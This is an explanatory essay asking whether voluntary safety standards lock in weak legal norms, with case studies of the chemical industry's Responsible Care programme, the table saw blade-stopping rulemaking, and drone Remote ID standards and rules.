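# Do voluntary standards written before regulation lock in weak safety norms?

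## What voluntary safety standards are and how they become law

A voluntary safety standard is a written technical or organisational requirement that no law obliges firms to follow when it first appears. It may set the load a ladder rung has to bear, the test a helmet has to pass, or the checks a company runs before it releases software. Governments often regulate an industry years after its firms have written such standards, and the standards usually stay in use afterwards. Legislators copy them, regulators accept them as proof of compliance, and courts consult them. Early standards can therefore affect the legal floor, the lowest level of safety the law allows, long after they are published.

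Whether voluntary standards strengthen or weaken safety norms is disputed. A standard may raise the minimum level of safety by showing what is feasible. It may also cause lock-in, in which that minimum, or common practice, stays below what lawmakers would otherwise have required and becomes hard to raise later.

### Who writes standards and how they vote

Most safety standards are written by committees at standards bodies, the organisations that draft and maintain them. ASTM International (originally the American Society for Testing and Materials) covers products from steel to drones. ETSI works on telecommunications in Europe, and the members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are national standards organisations. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a defence of private standards for AI, describes standards bodies ranging from consortia of companies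 to organisations that also include academics and civil society groups. Attending meetings takes time and money, and the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the US government's policy on standards, warns agencies that fees and modes of participation can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public.

A consensus standard is a voluntary standard that a committee at such a body adopts by agreement or vote. The circular defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". It also calls for open procedures, a right of appeal and a balance in which no single interest dominates.

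Under ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023), voting producers may not outnumber the users, consumers and general-interest members combined, and each company has one official vote however many staff it sends. A task group writes the draft. According to ASTM International's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026), a training document, the draft then needs two-thirds of the votes in a subcommittee and 90% in the main committee, not counting abstentions, and at least 60% of voting members must return a ballot each time. Anyone who votes no must give reasons in writing. The committee can set the objection aside as "not persuasive" only by another two-thirds vote; otherwise, the draft comes off the ballot.

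An ASTM standard must win 90% of the vote, so if 100 members vote, eleven can block it. Producers may hold up to half of the votes, in which case a little over a fifth of them are enough. Consumer advocates can also use this veto to block a weak first draft. Once a standard is published, however, the threshold helps those who want to keep it unchanged, because a stricter version must also win 90%. ASTM committees have to review each standard every five years, but they don't have to make it stricter.

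At ISO, national members vote on drafts. A draft passes if two-thirds of the members participating in the responsible committee favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. This threshold is easier to meet than ASTM's, but a minority can still block a draft.

A commitment is a public promise by named companies, usually with less detail than a standard and no test for compliance. A company might promise to "test for serious defects before sale", where a standard would name the test, the sample and the pass mark. For Mueller and Yoo, the point of a standard is to turn principles into measures that somebody can verify. A handful of companies can agree on a commitment quickly, and later abandon it, because neither step requires a ballot. The difference also has legal consequences in the United States, where the circular's definition of a standard excludes institutional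 codes of ethics.

### Six routes into law

The most direct way for a voluntary standard to become law is for a legislature or agency to write it into a statute or rule, often by citing the document's number instead of reprinting it. In California, for example, repairers of car air conditioning must own refrigerant-identification equipment that meets J1771, a standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers (Clark and Hadfield, 2020, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*). US federal regulations contain about 6,000 references to private standards, according to *U.S. Standards System*, a guide for exporters and regulators. A rule that cites one edition of a standard keeps requiring that edition until the agency amends the rule, even if the standards committee has published a better one. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to review such rules and make timely updates.

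A regulator can instead write its own rule and accept a standard as one means of complying with that rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this in 2022, when it accepted an ASTM standard as a way for drone makers to meet its rule on broadcasting a drone's identity.

European Union law has a stronger version. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, which supports a particular EU law. Once the Commission has officially cited the standard, sometimes with restrictions, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

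The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". An agency that wants a strength test for ladders, for example, has to look first for one that a committee has already adopted. Under OMB Circular A-119, a standard is impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purpose, so agencies don't have to accept a weak one. But an agency has to explain its choice in writing only if it departs from the consensus standard, which makes the committee's text the easier choice.

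Courts use standards as evidence of reasonable care when an injured person sues. Ignoring an industry standard weakens a manufacturer's defense, while following it helps but does not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court applied the same principle to industry custom. It held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

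The sixth route is forbearance, in which a regulator decides not to make a rule because a voluntary standard or commitment exists. In 2017 the US road-safety regulator rejected a petition for a rule on automatic emergency braking, after carmakers had pledged to fit the technology. For consumer products, US law even requires the regulator to rely on a voluntary standard if it is adequate and most firms follow it.

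### Two rival hypotheses

On the optimistic view, early standards build knowledge and lead firms to adopt practices that law later makes universal. Cihon (2019) made this case for AI in *Standards for AI Governance*. Experts on a committee agree on a practice, firms adopt it, and then treaties, national mandates and government purchasing rules make the nominally voluntary standard hard to avoid. Cihon's precedents include cybersecurity practices that international standards spread to nearly 160 countries. Clark and Hadfield cite an older example, securities regulation, which grew from the private rules of stock exchanges. If this view is right, legislators who act after a standard exists know what works and what it costs, and face less resistance because many firms already comply.

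Mueller and Yoo add that governments choose technical standards badly. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the police, but few people adopted it, and a researcher exposed serious flaws in its design. They argue that private standards compete and the better one wins, as Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. The example applies poorly to safety, because buyers notice range and speed more easily than a lower chance of injuring a stranger. A standard that protects strangers may win no customers. Cihon similarly concedes that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices far removed from any sale.

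The pessimistic hypothesis is that industry offers just enough to avert a stricter rule. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote the technical director of the American appliance makers' association as saying that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". They also cite a 1995 newspaper report on six Wall Street firms that tightened their controls on derivatives to head off legal limits. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, raise a separate objection that would hold even if every committee acted in good faith. Deciding how much risk to accept in return for a benefit is a choice about values, and they see a "democratic deficit" when industry makes that choice inside a technical standard.

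Neither hypothesis covers every motive. Innes and Sam (2008) list both deterring lobbying and trying to bring about tighter rules that raise rivals' costs among the reasons firms voluntarily cut pollution. A company that has already paid for a safety feature can gain from a law that makes its competitors buy it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers governments that turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. A weak agreement may sacrifice little safety in that situation, since a strong law was not available.

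### The economics of pre-emption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000, following a 1998 working paper of the same title) present a formal version of the pessimistic hypothesis in a three-stage model. First, firms choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Second, consumers who dislike the pollution observe this choice and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the firms lobby back, and the spending on both sides determines how strict the law is. Third, the firms produce and sell under whatever level of pollution control results.

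The firms can reason backwards from the second stage. Campaigners will stay at home if what they already have is worth at least as much to them as the law, minus the cost of winning it. Write *V* for the value to campaigners of the voluntary standard, *L* for the value of the law and *c* for the cost of winning. The standard averts the law when

*V* ≥ *L* − *c*

Suppose a strict law is worth 40 to campaigners and would cost them 10 to win, for a net gain of 30. Industry can avert the campaign by offering a voluntary standard worth just over 30 to campaigners. If the cost of winning falls to 3, perhaps because a scandal has already publicized the issue, the standard must be worth just over 37. In both cases, the standard falls short of the law by roughly the cost of the campaign. If winning would cost more than 40, a campaign isn't worth starting and industry need not offer anything.

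The model's main prediction is therefore that voluntary standards are stronger when the threat of law is credible. The simple arithmetic leaves out the fact that a voluntary step becomes the new starting point, and campaigners who lobby anyway may win something on top of it. Suppose industry has offered 37, and campaigners could raise the total to 42 at a cost of 3. Campaigning would leave them with 39, so an offer of 37 would not stop them. Where organising is very cheap, an offer large enough to prevent a campaign can cost firms more than they would lose in a fight over legislation. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms may then offer nothing and risk legislation.

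Firms also have to act together to pre-empt a law, because each would rather let its competitors pay for the effort. Pre-emption therefore succeeds over a wider range of costs when firms can coordinate, and a trade association or standards committee is a convenient place to do so.

Pre-emption need not leave the campaigners worse off. In the example, they end up with about 30 whether they fight or accept. The paper proves a stronger result: firms and consumers both do better under pre-emption than under the law they would otherwise have fought over, provided that one side's lobbying does not much change the effectiveness of the other's. This result assumes that the people who save money on lobbying are the same people who breathe the pollution. A pedestrian struck by a car has saved nothing on lobbying and just gets the lower level of protection. The contested law is also an imperfect benchmark,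 because in the model even that law requires less than would be best for society. Consumers are numerous and tend to leave the lobbying to one another.

The model also assumes that the voluntary step is binding, for example because the firm has built it into its machinery or staked its brand on it. This matters a great deal for real standards, because a pledge that companies can quietly drop may be worth 31 on the day they sign it and 12 three years later, after the campaign has dispersed.

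The paper's evidence concerns 17 toxic chemicals whose release no regulation limited. US emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, even after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution levels affect membership. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked firms to halve their emissions of these chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. By 1994 emissions had fallen by 42%, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that firms had to report. These results fit the prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that firms cut emissions to avoid embarrassment. A federal law had just begun to make each plant's releases public, and the firms whose share prices fell most at the first disclosure later cut their emissions by more than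 their industry peers.

### Four questions and a missing comparison

Four questions help to tell the hypotheses apart in a particular industry.

1. What did the text require? A standard that names a result and a test asks more of firms than one that asks for a plan, and a standard that describes what most firms already do asks almost nothing.
2. How many firms met it? Third-party assessment, a check by an organisation other than the company itself, is better evidence here than the company's own report.
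3. What did later law keep, drop or add? The optimistic hypothesis predicts that law extends the standard to firms that had held out, and perhaps adds to it. Under lock-in, law stops where the standard stopped or does not arrive.
4. Could anyone raise the level afterwards? The answer depends on the committee's voting rule and on the route into law. A regulator that has merely accepted a standard as a means of compliance can withdraw its acceptance, while a legislature that has copied one must pass an amendment.

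Lock-in is hard to prove because nobody can observe what a legislature would have required if the industry had written nothing. When a statute repeats a standard almost word for word, legislators may have learned something from the standard that they would otherwise have missed, or it may have kept them from asking for more. If the model is right, industries also write their best standards just when a strict law is most likely, so when a strong law follows a strong standard, both may owe more to public anger than to the committee that wrote the standard. Maxwell and colleagues met the problem in their own data. Firms began reporting toxic releases only in 1987, under the disclosure law whose effect the researchers wanted to measure, and without earlier figures they could not test that effect directly.

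There are some partial substitutes. Researchers can look at a country or state that regulated without a prior standard, though jurisdictions copy one another. An agency's first draft of a rule gives some idea of what the agency wanted before industry replied, though agencies may ask for more than they expect to get. The most useful document is often a regulator's written explanation for declining to act, since it may name the voluntary standard the regulator relied on.

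## Chemicals and table saws: two industries with decades of data

Lock-in has to be judged over the long run, because a standard that looks weak two years after publication may still improve. Most standards for drones, connected devices and AI are too new to show whether they will. Chemicals and table saws have longer records. American chemical makers adopted a joint safety programme in 1989, and a dispute over table saws began with a petition to the US product-safety regulator in 2003. Government agencies collected yearly figures on toxic releases and saw injuries, so researchers could check whether the voluntary measures reduced the harm.

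### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

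The codes required firms to have certain procedures and staff, but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. A firm could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to check the report. The association could expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

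King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a facility of that size and type would normally emit, and scored each one by how far it was above or below the estimate. A firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

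The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers and afterwards improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about the claim that Responsible Care made members worse, though they are more confident that it did not make them better.

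Members could still point to progress, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were in 1990 and left them fewer easy cuts to make.

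### Why pollution and accident results differ

Firms choose whether to join such a programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. If a firm joins because it expects trouble with its neighbours, its later record reflects both the programme and the trouble. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that uses something that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect the outcome. For each plant, they used characteristics of the parent company's other plants, which might push the parent to join but should not directly change the plant's own emissions. Using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme.

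The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly 70%. This time they used regulatory pressure over pollution as the instrument, assuming that it could lead a firm to join but would not otherwise affect accidents at its plants. If that pressure also led managers to run their plants more carefully, the estimate overstates the programme's effect.

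The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and kills its own workers, so a manager who learns a better procedure at an association meeting has good reason to use it. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant, and a code that sets no level of reduction does little to change that. Membership may even have protected polluters. King and Lenox describe it as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms harder to tell apart. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. Researchers also disagree about voluntary pollution programmes more generally. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the findings as ranging from quite effective to counterproductive.

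King and Lenox thought that sanctions administered by "informed outsiders" might be needed. They compared the chemical association with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body of American nuclear plants, which had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such regulator to back its codes.

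The chemical industry later tightened its programme somewhat. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of the change, reports that the industry made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

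Under outside certification, firms could no longer grade themselves. Certification alone could not make a vague goal demanding, because an auditor can check only what a code requires. The pollution and accident studies both end in 2001, before outside certification began, so it cannot have caused the fall in accidents. The association tightened its rules without waiting for a law, which is evidence against the idea that a weak voluntary standard must stay weak, although the tightening took 16 years.

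### The duty to rely on voluntary standards

Responsible Care operated alongside pollution laws and could not legally displace them. In the United States, however, a voluntary standard for a consumer product can take the place of a mandatory one. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act (15 U.S.C. § 2056), the Consumer Product Safety Commission "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if compliance would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely.

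An industry can meet these conditions even after the Commission has started work on a rule. A related provision (published on govinfo, the US government's document archive) requires the Commission to end its proceeding if it decides to rely on an existing voluntary standard. A standard counts as existing once the organisation that developed it gives final approval, even if it has not yet taken effect.

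The Act lets the Commission override an inadequate standard but puts the burden of proof on the Commission. Before issuing a rule, it must find that the existing standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough, or that too few firms will follow it. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would reduce the risk enough. In the pre-emption model, industry offers just enough to avert a law. Here Congress has defined how much is enough, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid a rule can aim for that level.

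### Table saws and the UL 987 standard

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, began to wonder in 1999 whether a saw could stop its blade fast enough to save a finger. His company, SawStop, developed a system that puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal and releases a brake. The brake stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. Each activation uses up a brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade.

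Gass and colleagues petitioned the Commission in April 2003 to require such protection on all table saws, and saws with the technology have been on sale in the United States since 2004. The Commission describes this history in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023), its last proposed rule. The voluntary standard at the time was UL 987, first published in 1971 by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing and standards organisation. UL revised its requirements for blade guards in 2005 and 2007. From January 2010 the standard required a modular guard, which users can take off in parts, and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that keeps the cut wood from pinching it. UL made these revisions while the petition was pending, which fits the pre-emption model but does not establish why UL acted.

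The guards cover the blade but do nothing once a hand has reached it. In 2015 and 2016 UL held ballots on adding a blade-stopping requirement. The proposals limited the cut to 4 millimetres when a probe imitating a finger approached the blade at one metre per second. UL had identified 4 millimetres as the depth beyond which a simple cut becomes one that needs more significant medical attention. The Commission's staff supported both proposals, but both failed. In 2017 UL published a test for measuring the depth of cut, but only as a recommended practice, so manufacturers' saws did not have to pass it.

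The Commission had formally opened a rulemaking in 2011, eight years after the petition. In 2017 it proposed nearly the same requirement that had failed at UL, with a limit of 3.5 millimetres because the test probe has no outer layer of skin. The proposed rule let manufacturers choose how to meet the limit. Bosch, for example, had built a saw that dropped the blade with an explosive discharge instead of braking it.

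### Whether the guards worked

The Commission could issue the rule only if the guard standard was inadequate. Its main evidence was injury data from a national sample of hospital emergency departments, which showed no statistically significant trend after 2010.

| Year | Blade-contact injuries | Amputations | Injuries per 10,000 saws in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 3,500 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 4,700 | 37.2 |
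| 2020 | 34,600 | 4,700 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 3,400 | 29.9 |

These are estimates with wide margins of error, and the Commission did not adjust them for how much people used their saws. Still, by its account most saws in use had modular guards by the end of the period. It concluded that people removed the new guards for the same reasons as the old ones, such as to see the blade or make certain cuts. The manufacturers' own trade group, the Power Tool Institute, analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. About 35% involved saws with modular guards, and more than half of those users had taken the guard off.

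The Commission's own staff complicated the case when they examined injuries from 2017 in detail and found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the guard standard. The Power Tool Institute argued that this showed the voluntary process was working. Gass and David Pittle replied that such a large effect was hard to reconcile with the flat injury figures. If half of all saws had a guard that cut the risk to a seventh, injuries per saw would be about 43% lower than if none did, other things being equal. The national data show no drop close to that size. The Commission also noted that the study covered a single year, could not identify the guard in about a fifth of cases, and did not establish whether more careful people had bought the newer saws.

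The national trend is the better evidence of what the standard achieved in practice, but it took a long time to collect. The Commission estimated that small bench saws last about ten years and large cabinet saws about 24, so saws with a new guard replace older ones slowly. A regulator that must show that a revised standard is inadequate may have to wait years for the necessary injury data.

Compliance also varied by type of saw. The Power Tool Institute estimated that 80% of the bench saws sold in 2017 had modular guards and riving knives, but only 33% of mid-sized contractor saws and 25% of cabinet saws did.

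### The dispute over cost and patents

The Commission issued a revised proposal in October 2023 by a vote of 3 to 1. Its staff estimated that blade contact caused 49,176 medically treated injuries a year, at a cost to society of $3.97 billion. They also estimated that the rule would have net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, but they calculated that range as if the technology would prevent all of the harm. If it prevented 90%, as the Commission assumed elsewhere in the same analysis, the range would be about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

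Pain and suffering, which the staff valued from jury awards, made up 69% of the injury costs. Adler, who supported the rule, used the 2017 estimates to argue that its benefits would still cover its costs if pain and suffering were excluded. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations with no severe injuries. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, Commissioner Richard Trumka objected even to the proposed three-year delay before the rule took effect, because he expected 150,000 more severe injuries in that time.

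Manufacturers and many woodworkers objected to the price. The cheapest bench saws cost less than $150, and the staff expected their price to rise to $400 or more. Table saw sales could fall by 17% to 50%. Some people who could no longer afford a new saw might keep an older one or cut wood with a more dangerous tool. Several commenters who owned SawStop machines still thought buyers should be free to choose. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, called the Commission's analysis of the effects on small firms deficient. Seven of the 23 suppliers were small, and the Commission accepted that some might leave the market.

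The economic case for the rule also depended on how well the disputed guards worked. If they worked as well as the 2017 study suggested, the voluntary standard would already be preventing many of the injuries, so the Commission expected the rule's net benefits to range from slightly negative to positive.

Patents made the problem harder. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission blocked imports of the Bosch saw at SawStop's request, after finding that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents. A safety rule could therefore have forced competitors to pay SawStop or leave the market. The staff's cost-benefit analysis of the rule left out royalties because these payments move money between firms without using up resources, but buyers might still have paid them through higher prices.

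SawStop tried to meet this objection in February 2024 by pledging to make one patent freely available once a rule took effect (Occupational Health & Safety, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*, 2024). Three months later it sued Felder, an equipment maker whose rival system the Commission's staff had cited as evidence of competition. The lawsuit weakened the Commission's argument that a rule would encourage competing designs. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) notes that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had offered only one. A binding offer to license all the necessary patents on fixed terms would have answered the objection better.

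### Withdrawal of the rule

In August 2025, the Commission, under new leadership, announced that it would drop the table saw rule and several others. CPSC quoted Feldman, by then acting chairman, as objecting to rules that "diminish consumer choice" or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. SawStop belongs to a German company. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also recommended abandoning the proposal, over the objections of the National Consumers League.

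The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025, when the Federal Register (2025) published the Commission's notice that it did not intend to issue a final rule. Any future rule must begin with a new proposal. The guard requirements are now in a successor standard, UL 62841-3-1, which still does not require blade-stopping technology.

The 22 years between the petition and the withdrawal are only partly evidence of lock-in. The guard standard meant the Commission had to meet an extra legal test and gave manufacturers an argument against the rule, while the failed ballots kept the stronger requirement out of the voluntary standard. But the Commission twice judged the standard inadequate and proposed a stricter rule. When it withdrew the proposal, its leaders cited cost, choice and competition, objections that would have existed without UL 987. They did not claim that the guards were good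 enough. States can still set their own requirements, because the Act overrides state product-safety requirements only where a federal standard for the same risk is in force.

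## Drones: identification standards and geofencing

In 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring companies together to develop consensus standards for identifying drones in flight, and then to issue regulations or guidance based on them. The resulting rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), was published with the FAA's reasons for most of its clauses, so it is unusually easy to trace how the standard influenced the law.

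DJI, the Chinese firm that makes most consumer drones, went further than the law required by programming its aircraft not to fly near airports. It dropped this restriction in the United States in 2025.

### What a drone broadcasts

A drone's pilot may be standing several streets away, and the registration number on the aircraft is too small to read from the ground. Remote identification, or Remote ID, deals with this by making the drone send a short radio message at least once a second. The message uses the same kind of signal as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so an ordinary phone nearby can receive it.

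Under the US rule, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts a serial number or a temporary session number, along with its position, altitude and velocity. It also broadcasts the control station's position and altitude, the time, and whether the drone is in an emergency. The reported positions must be accurate to within 100 feet, with 95% probability. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. Drones with neither may fly only within the pilot's sight at FAA-approved sites.

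The FAA compares Remote ID to a digital licence plate. Anyone in range can read the message a drone broadcasts, but the owner's name stays in a registration database that is generally closed to the public. Remote ID doesn't restrict where a drone can fly. It makes flights safer only if pilots behave better because they can be identified, or if someone receives the message and acts on it.

### From the ASTM standard to the rule

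ASTM published its first Remote ID standard, F3411-19, in 2019. It covered broadcast identification, in which the drone transmits directly to nearby receivers, and network identification, in which it sends the information over the internet to a service company that can pass it to users anywhere.

On 31 December 2019 the FAA proposed to require both methods for most drones. A drone would have had to connect to a service company whenever the internet was available, and be designed not to take off without that connection. The agency received about 53,000 comments, many of them from hobbyists. Rural pilots had no reliable signal, and others objected to paying for a data plan and a subscription. Privacy groups and companies worried about who would hold the flight records. Several commenters warned that an attack on the service companies could ground drones across the country, including those of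 emergency services.

The FAA had meanwhile convened a group of prospective service companies to work out the details. The companies pointed out problems, including that they would have to write specifications for connecting drones that nobody had yet designed. The agency admitted that it had not foreseen many of these problems and removed the network requirement. Its estimate of the rule's net cost over ten years fell from $582 million to $227 million.

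AT&T, Qualcomm and the drone-traffic company AirMap all supported network identification. *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules* (Reichmann, 2021) reported that Wing, a drone-delivery company, opposed its removal, so industry did not simply bargain the requirement away. Some of these firms stood to profit from the stricter rule, since a mobile network earns money from every drone that needs a data connection. But the American Civil Liberties Union considered broadcasting sufficient for security, and the FAA judged it adequate for the flights allowed at the time, in which the pilot normally kept the drone in sight.

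What the standard left out may still have affected the outcome. Companies complained that the network connection had no standardised interface, and the FAA noted that the service companies would have to meet requirements beyond existing industry standards. Regulators find it easier to require something when a committee has already worked out how to do it.

### Standard and rule, clause by clause

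F3411-19 was available to the FAA while it turned its proposal into a final rule, and commenters often urged the agency to follow it. The FAA followed the standard on some points and overrode it on others.

| Subject | ASTM standard | FAA rule | Direction of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | F3411-19 covers broadcast and network | Broadcast only | The FAA dropped the network method after public comments |
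| Velocity | Included in F3411-19 | Missing from the proposal, required in the final rule | Standard to rule |
| Pilot's location | F3411-19 supports restricting access to authorised users and allows the take-off point instead | Public, and current unless the drone uses an add-on module | The rule overrode the standard |
| Message format | Set out in detail | Must be publicly available, but the FAA does not specify it | The rule left the details to industry |
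| Tamper resistance | The 2022 version hides certain settings from the user | The design must make tampering harder | The FAA added to the standard |

Velocity is the clearest case of the standard raising the legal requirement. The FAA left it out of the proposed rule but added it to the final one, explaining that this would bring the rule closer to F3411-19 and to practice abroad.

Whether to make the pilot's location public was a much harder dispute. Drone pilots described assaults and threats, some with firearms, by people who objected to their flights. An FAA advisory committee had recommended that the public see only the drone's identifier, and commenters pointed out that F3411-19 supported a similar restriction. The FAA kept the location public anyway, arguing that encryption would add cost and complexity and that emergency workers on the scene might need to reach a pilot quickly. Whether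 this made the rule safer depends on whose safety one counts, but the agency plainly did not treat the committee's text as a limit on what it could require.

The FAA deliberately left other details open. It required an emergency signal but let industry decide which emergencies to report, because it thought industry was in the best position to choose. It also declined to specify what level of radio interference counts as harmful or how to correct errors in the message. A manufacturer therefore cannot build a compliant drone from the rule alone and must also follow a means of compliance that the agency has accepted. Anyone may submit one, though the FAA particularly encouraged standards bodies to do so.

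ASTM responded in 2022 by revising the general standard as F3411-22a and writing a second document, F3586-22, to fit it to American law. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Remote ID Means of Compliance* (2022) describes F3586-22 as an "overlay" that identifies which parts of the general standard are mandatory, substitutes values where needed and overrides some options. By this stage the influence ran mostly from the rule to the standard. The arrangement lets ASTM keep one message format for many countries while each regulator sets its own minimum.

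ASTM submitted the overlay in May 2022. That August, the FAA accepted it with additions in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), because it found one clause too weak. The clause protected the system by masking particular items from user input. The FAA added that the system must protect the message from alteration by any person and include techniques that make the equipment harder to modify or disable. Manufacturers must also determine whether masking is enough and add other protection if it isn't.

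This power to accept a standard with changes helps guard against lock-in. It let the FAA strengthen a weak clause without rejecting the standard or persuading 90% of an ASTM committee to vote for the change. The FAA made its additions in a notice about a page long, which it later corrected with another notice. Raising the minimum in the rule itself would take a new rulemaking.

The process favoured companies that had helped draft the standard, F3586-22. The FAA accepted it only five weeks before manufacturers had to comply, and then announced that it might not penalise violations during the first three months. In its Federal Register notice, the agency said it expected firms that had helped develop the standard to need less time than others to design compliant drones. Other firms could buy the text for $80, but only after the committee had finished it.

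### Forged messages

Remote ID messages are easy to forge. Someone with a cheap transmitter can broadcast messages for a drone that does not exist, or use the serial number of somebody else's drone. The requirement for tamper resistance doesn't prevent this, because it protects the equipment on a compliant drone and the forger uses different equipment. The FAA also suggested that manufacturers might meet the requirement with measures as modest as anti-tamper stickers.

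The usual remedy is a digital signature. The drone uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and a receiver checks the code against the message with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid code for a false message. Anybody can still read the message, so a signature is compatible with the FAA's ban on encrypting the required information.

Before the rule was final, some commenters warned that forged broadcasts could make drones appear to be in the air when none were. Airbus's drone-traffic unit proposed a minimum authenticity requirement, and the company Ax Enterprize proposed a protocol for verifying the sender and checking that the drone was in a registry. The FAA adopted neither proposal. The agency's own draft rule had included a general cybersecurity requirement, without specifying a method, but this was removed along with the internet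 connection requirement. The FAA agreed with a group of drone pilots that broadcasting raised no cybersecurity concerns.

That reasoning is weak. Removing the internet connection protects a drone from attacks over the internet, but it does nothing to ensure that a radio message is genuine. F3411 has an optional place for authentication data, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules of the internet, has since published a way to use it, but the rule does not require it. On authentication, the law required no more than the standard did, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts, although the FAA had heard arguments for requiring more and rejected them for its own reasons.

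### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how useful the system was in practice. Its report *Drones* (2024) draws on interviews with a non-representative sample of 23 police, government and industry groups. Local police knew little about Remote ID. One force thought it could help but did not know how to use it.

Police who did receive a drone's number could not look up the owner themselves. They had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also dealt with matters such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law-enforcement agencies that discussed the issue with the auditors said this would significantly delay a response and they needed the information in real time. The Department of Homeland Security said even a working phone app would not bring the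 full benefit without an extensive network of sensors to pick up the signals.

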